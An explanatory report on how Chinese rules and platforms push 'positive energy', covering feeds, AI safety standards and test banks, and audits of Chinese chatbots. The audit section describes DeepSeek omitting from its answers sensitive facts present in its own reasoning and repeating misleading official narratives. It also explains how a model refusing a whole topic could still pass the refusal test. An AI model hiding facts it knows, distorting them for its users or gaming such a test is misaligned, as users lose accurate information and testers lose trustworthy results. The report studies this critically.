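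The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: eight violations of core socialist values, nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations, seven violations of other people's rights, and two risks concerning the accuracy and reliability of sensitive services such as medical information. The group on core values closely follows the bans in Article 4 of the generative AI measures, which cover subversion, harm to national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false and harmful information, and anything else the law prohibits. A model therefore violates the values under the standard by producing banned content, and does not fail merely because it never mentions patriotism or harmony.

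Testing begins with the training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, a company must check a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or harmful, the company may not collect from that source. It checks again after collection, then filters everything before training. To test the model's output, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each risk in the groups on core values and discrimination. It updates this bank at least once a month. It also builds two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions the model should answer.

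| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type of data | 98% acceptable |
| Model output, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Model output, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
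| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

None of these tests rewards praise. In a clause on accuracy, the standard asks companies to bring output closer to common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception", a phrase that resembles the platform rules' "mainstream value orientation". The standard requires only services for children to actively display beneficial content, meaning content that benefits children's physical and mental health.

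The 2024 document went a little further, with a clause that the 2025 standard omits. It required providers, in every conversation, to check the user's input for safety and "guide the model to generate positive content" (引导模型生成积极正向内容). This is the closest either technical text comes to a duty to promote. The clause applied to the output itself, and providers had to report whether they complied. But the document did not define positive content or set a pass mark for it, and because the clause also covered checking users' input, it may have meant little more than steering the model away from dangerous prompts.

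### Questions a model must not refuse

The standard is designed to stop companies from having their models decline every question about China, which could let them avoid most political trouble. Under the standard, providers should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal or harmful content, and answer all others. The bank of questions the model should answer must cover China's system (制度, which includes its political system), beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Each topic needs at least 20 questions. The bank for a specialised model can leave out topics the model doesn't deal with, but the model must then refuse questions about them.

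This requirement comes closer to promotion than anything else in the standard, though the standard still allows neutral answers. If a tester asks how China's legislature works, refusing to answer counts against the model under the refusal test, and calling the legislature a sham could count as harming the national image. A dry description of how deputies are chosen passes, as does praise. A cautious company may well train its model on official descriptions, which are usually favourable.

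The test is also less demanding than it looks, because a model that refused every question on one sensitive topic would probably still pass. Suppose a company includes only 20 questions on China's system in a bank of 500. A model that refused all of them but answered everything else would refuse about 12 questions in a random sample of 300, and the limit is 15. Refusing a second topic as well would probably make it fail.

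### Companion chatbots and digital humans

The companion AI measures, in force since July 2026, cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research. The full text, which the law firm City-Yuwa translated into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), does not mention positive energy. Article 3 uses the related phrase "upward and toward good", but only to describe what the state will promote. Article 8 bans output that violates core socialist values.

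Article 11 adds a new requirement that training data conform to core socialist values as well as the law. The December 2025 draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), also required datasets to "embody fine traditional Chinese culture". As in 2023, the drafters removed "embody" before the final version. A company can probably meet the remaining requirement by filtering out offending material, whereas the deleted one would have required it to add approved material.

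The draft companion measures had no fines of their own. The final measures allow fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for refusing to correct a breach or for serious cases, and up to 200,000 yuan where a breach harms someone's life or health.

Article 13 does require one kind of uplifting output. When a user shows extreme emotion, the service must promptly generate content that calms the person and encourages them to seek help. This duty is meant to protect the user and is unrelated to the Party's image. Commentary on the measures also emphasises user protection. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies emotional manipulation as the central concern and mentions no duty to promote approved content. In Guo's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026), a state media report from the day the measures took effect, a law school dean said the measures would push companies away from maximum immersion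 and towards healthier interaction with clear limits.

In April 2026 the CAC also published draft rules on digital virtual humans, such as virtual presenters and customer service avatars. The rules would require prominent labels and forbid virtual intimate relationships with under-18s, according to Reuters' *China Moves To Regulate Digital Humans* (2026). According to a press summary, *The National Internet Information Office seeks opinions*, the draft encourages wider use while ensuring that intelligence is "used for good". The rules were still a draft in August, when the legal scholar Chen Bing called for their quick adoption in *构建良性治理生态,促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* (2026). Chen describes duties to review content, respond to emergencies and stop violations from spreading, but no duty to spread positive energy. These sources only summarise the draft, so the phrase could still appear in it.

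The same official vocabulary may soon apply to internet services in general. In July 2026 the CAC published a second consultation draft of the *互联网信息服务管理办法* (2026), the basic regulation on internet information services. Article 3 calls for an online ecosystem that is "positive and healthy, upward and toward good". Article 12 would require people working in the industry to keep to the correct political direction, public opinion guidance and value orientation, as the deep synthesis rules require of providers.

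### An article about a flood

Suppose a user asks a general-purpose chatbot to write an article about a flood that killed sixty people in a Chinese city. An accurate account of the rainfall, the deaths and the damage breaks none of the bans in the generative AI measures, however sad it is. A paragraph about the rescuers would make the article the kind of content that Article 5 encourages, but the company running the chatbot may leave it out. If the algorithm rules apply to chatbots, the company has to spread positive energy in general, but those rules don't require it to do so in every answer.

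The paragraph about the rescuers also has to be true. If an AI-generated story about an invented fireman who saved ten children is presented as news, it breaks the ban on fake news in Article 6 of the deep synthesis rules, even though the story is uplifting.

The user then asks why the flood warning came so late. The question is neither extreme nor an obvious attempt to draw out illegal content, so under the safety standard the model should answer. But a tester might decide that an answer blaming the authorities harms the national image. The company also has a content producer's responsibilities, which include taking measures against "improper" comment on natural disasters. The 2020 rules class such comment as harmful but don't explain what makes it improper. Citing the findings of an official inquiry is much safer than letting the model draw its own conclusions.

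A cautious company would therefore want its chatbot to give the official death toll, describe the rescue and leave the question of blame to the authorities. Such answers would look much like positive energy, although the bans alone are enough to produce them.

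## What companies do in feeds and in AI models

Companies promoted positive energy in feeds before any rule required it. Their staff can pin an approved item to a fixed place on a trending list regardless of its traffic, or move items up and down by hand. They can also show state media posts to more people than the ranking software would, and group suitable videos under a hashtag or in a separate section.

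In early 2018, regulators made Weibo take its trending list offline for a week. The list came back with a pinned official news section called "New Era", one of Xi's slogans.

Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app and the Chinese sister of TikTok, created a separate trending section called Positive Energy. In a 2020 study, Chen, Kaye and Zeng went through the app screen by screen and analysed more than 800 videos from the section. They concluded that Douyin was promoting the state's agenda through a new, "playful" form of patriotism. By June 2018, more than 500 government accounts had promoted positive energy on Douyin, and their videos had over 1.6 billion views. The view count doesn't measure how many people wanted to watch the videos, because Douyin plays recommended videos automatically when a user opens the app.

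Government departments also work with Douyin on particular topics. In 2018, Douyin and the Ministry of Public Security promoted the hashtag "Salute my super hero" to build support for the police and army, according to *The Pervasive Presence of Chinese Government Content on Douyin Trending Videos* (Lu and Pan, 2022). Governments at various levels have also run "positive energy" challenges, which invite users to post uplifting videos.

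### ByteDance's apology

The best-known corporate statement on positive energy is an apology that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, posted on WeChat at about 4 a.m. on 11 April 2018, almost two years before the content ecosystem rules took effect. The day before, the state media regulator had ordered ByteDance to close Neihan Duanzi, a joke-sharing app with 17 million users. The app's videos were often pornographic or vulgar, according to Caixin Global's *Regulator Finds Nothing to Laugh About With Joke-Sharing App* (2018).

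In the translation by China Media Project, Zhang admitted neglecting the company's responsibility to steer users towards information with positive energy. Zhang also wrote that ByteDance had placed "excessive emphasis on the role of technology" and had failed to see that core socialist values must guide it. The letter promised several changes:

- more distribution for "authoritative" media, meaning official Party outlets
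- a stronger editor-in-chief system, with people correcting the faults of algorithms and automated review
- an increase in review staff from 6,000 to 10,000
- staff training in core socialist values and public opinion guidance, with social responsibility counted in business assessments

Only the promise about official media is clearly a promise to promote content. Reviewers can promote good material as well as remove bad material, but in his letter Zhang presents the extra staff as a way to fix failures of review.

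China Media Project's *That Time the ByteDance CEO Groveled* (2024) places the letter in the Party's tradition of *jiantao*, a political confession made to those in power. The letter was written overnight, and it is good evidence of what officials wanted to hear but much weaker evidence of what ByteDance's engineers later did to the ranking software.

No published penalty was imposed solely for promoting too little positive energy. This episode is the closest known case, but the regulator closed the app because of the content it carried. Zhang cited the failure to spread positive energy in his account of the deeper causes. The later warning to Toutiao over its trending list also concerned harmful content.

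### What trends on Douyin

Lu and Pan have measured in the most detail what a Chinese platform displays prominently. Between 18 March and 17 June 2020, they recorded every topic on Douyin's trending page once an hour. They later collected the videos attached to each topic, a total of 50,813 videos on 9,946 topics. Four native Chinese speakers sorted the accounts that posted the videos by who ran them, and the topics by subject.

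Leaving out Covid-19, 42.5 per cent of the trending videos came from accounts run by the Party, the government or official media. Ordinary users supplied 30.8 per cent, celebrities 14.7 per cent and non-official media 12.0 per cent.

Much of what the official accounts posted had nothing to do with politics:

| Subject of official accounts' trending videos | Share |
|---|---|
| Propaganda | 33.7% |
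| Human interest | 30.0% |
| Breaking news | 14.0% |
| Entertainment | 10.4% |
| Positive energy | 8.1% |
| Business news | 3.8% |

The figure for positive energy looks small because Lu and Pan define the term more narrowly than the Party does. They count stories about role models, morality and happiness, such as one about a delivery driver who saved six people who had fainted, but only if the story does not involve the state. They count a video about a heroic official as propaganda, though the Party would call both kinds of story positive energy.

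Together, the two categories made up about 42 per cent of the official accounts' videos, or roughly 18 per cent of all the trending videos in the sample. That figure is too high for what the Party means by "positive energy", because the propaganda category also includes road closure notices and stories about police brutality in the United States. On the narrow definition, positive energy videos from official accounts made up about 3 per cent of trending videos.

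Official accounts may have done well because Douyin favoured them or because they posted a great deal of material that people liked. Lu and Pan tried to separate these explanations by looking at topics that only official accounts had discussed, on the theory that the government had asked Douyin to list them. Propaganda was more common in these topics, making up 49.8 per cent of the videos from government and Party accounts. The theory is plausible, but a topic such as the appointment of Shanghai's acting mayor might attract only official accounts without a government request.

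The study also cannot show what the content ecosystem rules changed, because Lu and Pan began collecting topics less than three weeks after the rules took effect and had no earlier period for comparison.

A larger study by Lu, Pan and two colleagues, published in 2025, covered more than five million videos from over 18,000 official Douyin accounts. *Propaganda from the Bottom Up*, a Stanford SCCEI research brief on the study, reports that local governments' videos focused more on everyday virtue than on ideology or nationalism, and drew more likes, shares and comments than videos from central accounts. When central and local accounts posted matching videos, a local account had usually posted first. A platform looking for positive energy therefore has a large supply of official videos that users already like, and may not need to force many on them.

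### Feeds in 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent evidence about feeds shows platforms suppressing pessimistic content. In late September 2025 the CAC began a two-month campaign against content that incites "excessively pessimistic sentiment" or spreads ideas such as "hard work is useless". According to Magzter's *BE HAPPY OR ELSE*, platforms suspended or banned two bloggers who had recommended working less, an influencer who had argued that staying single made financial sense, and a commentator who had said that China lagged behind the West in quality of life.

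Such cases can have more than one cause. Around the same time, a platform temporarily stopped Zhang Xuefeng, an influencer known for blunt career advice, from gaining followers. A provincial state news outlet had criticised his commercial view of education, which suggests that he was penalised for cynicism. But Index on Censorship noted that a video had also leaked of Zhang pledging 100 million yuan towards an invasion of Taiwan. The authorities may have objected more to this pledge than to his career advice.

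People still do much of the reviewing. ChinaFile's *‘Survival Comes First’* (2025) put the number of online content moderators in the tens of thousands, most of them young. Platforms have said much less about how heavily their ranking software now favours official accounts, so outsiders can seldom tell why a video is prominent.

### Training text

An AI company can influence a model's answers at several stages, starting with the training text. Chinese state-backed bodies supply some of that text. In December 2023, a committee of the Cyber Security Association of China announced the first batch of a Chinese basic corpus for large models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Chinese Basic AI Corpus*. The association released version 4.0 of its Chinese Internet Basic Corpus, which contains 120 gigabytes, in Jinan on 15 September 2026. It plans to keep developing the corpus with the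 national internet emergency centre and other bodies, according to 钛媒体's *中文互联网基础语料4.0发布，数据量120GB* (2026).

The association says it aims to give the AI industry a sound base of data. The headline of IT之家's *中文互联网基础语料 4.0 发布* (2026) describes the data as "trusted" (可信), which could refer to accuracy, legality or politics. An outsider, the translator David Cowhig, claims in *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure* (2026) that the corpus also screens out suspect ideas. The same piece includes a more ordinary explanation, that the open web contains too little good Chinese text and that adding books, magazines and government documents makes models better at Chinese.

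Both explanations are probably right. A collection rich in government documents improves a model's Chinese and also teaches it the official account of events. But the corpus is small by current standards. *CCI4.0* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate dataset with a similar name, published by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, that totals about 35 terabytes. Its Chinese web text alone is 5.2 terabytes, more than forty times the size of the association's corpus. A developer could increase the smaller corpus's influence by training a model on it repeatedly, but nothing published shows that any company does.

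The academy has described how it cleaned an earlier version, released in April 2024. It drew on sources it considered reliable and removed unsafe text using keywords, poor-quality text using a trained classifier, and duplicates. The choice of sources could still tilt the dataset towards official media, which is the most likely way for promotion to enter a training set without being a written goal.

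### Fine-tuning, filters and stock replies

After training a model on general text, developers fine-tune it by training it further on examples of good answers or by rewarding the answers that reviewers prefer. A company that wanted its model to praise the Party could do so more precisely through fine-tuning than by changing the general text, because it could choose the answer to each kind of question.

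*CVC*, a paper on aligning models with Chinese values, offers a large collection of value rules for this stage and argues that existing methods have a Western cultural bias. It is a research proposal and does not show what Doubao or Qwen learned. Companies seldom publish the political examples they use, so most claims about this stage are inferences from a model's answers.

Filters work outside the model. One checks the user's question before it reaches the model, and another checks the answer before or while the user reads it. When a filter finds a problem, the service can substitute a stock reply. In January 2025, journalists testing DeepSeek's app saw answers on sensitive subjects begin to appear and then vanish, replaced by a suggestion to talk about something else. The model had started to answer, so a separate check must have removed the answer.

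The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) said in Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2 September 2026) that ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot have tightened their review of training and output content. The CAC did not explain what the companies now reject. It also reported that a national campaign against AI misuse has so far removed more than 5.61 million items and taken action against over 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps.

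The campaign targeted AI-made false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors. Xinhua's examples included accounts that copied public figures' faces and voices, and sites whose AI characters produced sexual dialogue, but none involved a chatbot that was too pessimistic about China.

According to *PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items* (Cowhig, 2026), Zhuang Rongwen, a deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department, wrote that campaigns across the wider internet removed 828 million items and acted against 170 million accounts between 2021 and 2025. Officials can easily count deletions, but they have published no comparable total for approved items that companies promoted.

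### What audits of Chinese models find

A Chinese model may refuse a political question, answer it but leave out important facts, or answer in terms that favour the Party. Auditors have found more refusals and omissions, which show that a company is avoiding trouble, than favourable framing, which is the only one of the three that is evidence of promotion.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and abroad, in Chinese and English. They took the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. DeepSeek and Ernie Bot refused about a third of the questions, while the American GPT and Llama models refused fewer than 3 per cent.

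When the Chinese models did answer, their responses were shorter and contained more errors. Some left out the central fact or denied the premise of the question. In one response, a model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel laureate who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist. That answer keeps readers from learning about Liu but doesn't make the Party look good.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, gave DeepSeek 646 politically sensitive prompts and compared its written reasoning with its final answers. The answers often left out sensitive facts that appeared in the reasoning, especially facts about government accountability and collective action. They also occasionally added language that resembled state propaganda. The main finding is omission, but the added language is some evidence of favourable framing.

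The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation came closest to measuring promotion. In September 2025 it reported that three DeepSeek models had repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as four American models. Repeating a false official account goes beyond silence, but the ratio does not show how often the models did it, and a count of misleading claims leaves out answers that are accurate and flattering. The center is also part of a government that treats DeepSeek as a rival, so it would be useful for researchers elsewhere to repeat the result.

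Favourable answers might come from the training text without anyone at the company intending them. For decades, censors have removed critical material from the Chinese web while state media have added their own, so any model trained on that web will absorb some of the official view.

This explanation does not account well for refusals. In Pan and Xu's tests, the Chinese models remained more restrictive than foreign ones even when the questions were in English, a language with plenty of critical accounts. It also fails to explain the omissions that Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara found, because the model had produced the missing facts a moment earlier. Later training is a better explanation for both.

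The training text remains a serious possible explanation for why models describe the government favourably. Existing audits compare finished products that differ in both training text and fine-tuning, and most of the models they tested have since been replaced. A better test would train two models on the same Chinese text, fine-tune only one of them to Chinese requirements, and compare how warmly they describe the government.

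### Has the mood online changed?

In September 2026, Li Yuan of the New York Times reported that pessimism had become a lasting part of the everyday feed on Chinese social media, where it had once flared up mainly after disasters and scandals (Yuan 2026, *Çin'de ekonomik kriz karamsarlığı büyütürken, sosyal medya hızla kararıyor*, a Turkish translation of the report). If promotion worked as the Party hopes, social media should instead have become more cheerful, or at least more confident in the government.

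One of the most popular recent videos on Bilibili, a video site, was a half-serious guide to surviving homelessness, with more than six million views. It advised sleeping near rubbish bins, where "supplies" are constantly renewed. Viewers called it a compulsory course for young people in 2026.

Some of the mockery depends on official promotion. Users leave sarcastic comments under posts by government accounts, which already have large audiences. Christian Göbel, a China scholar at the University of Vienna, calls this "subversive amplification", according to a summary of Yuan's report in Taiwan's Liberty Times. When a platform shows an official post to more people, more people can also see the jokes beneath it.

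Heavier pressure has sometimes backfired. In April 2026 the Ministry of State Security published an article accusing foreign organisations of funding influencers who promote "lying flat", the practice of opting out of overwork. Users replied that people were lying flat because of low pay, long hours and a lack of jobs, and the ministry closed the comments.

The economy is the most obvious reason for the gloom. Official youth unemployment reached 17.9 per cent in July, and a long property slump had reduced the value of many families' largest asset. The mood might have been even darker without the policy. Yuan's evidence also consists of striking examples and observers' impressions rather than counts. For example, "Teacher Li", who tracks Chinese online opinion, described an "exponential" rise in pessimistic and subversive posts.

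Even so, the examples are hard to reconcile with a policy that controls what people feel. Platforms had been required to spread positive energy for more than four years, yet pessimistic material was still reaching the top of their lists. The homelessness guide briefly became Bilibili's second most popular video, and a hashtag on the lifestyle app Xiaohongshu urging people to hold on to their money had almost 120 million views.
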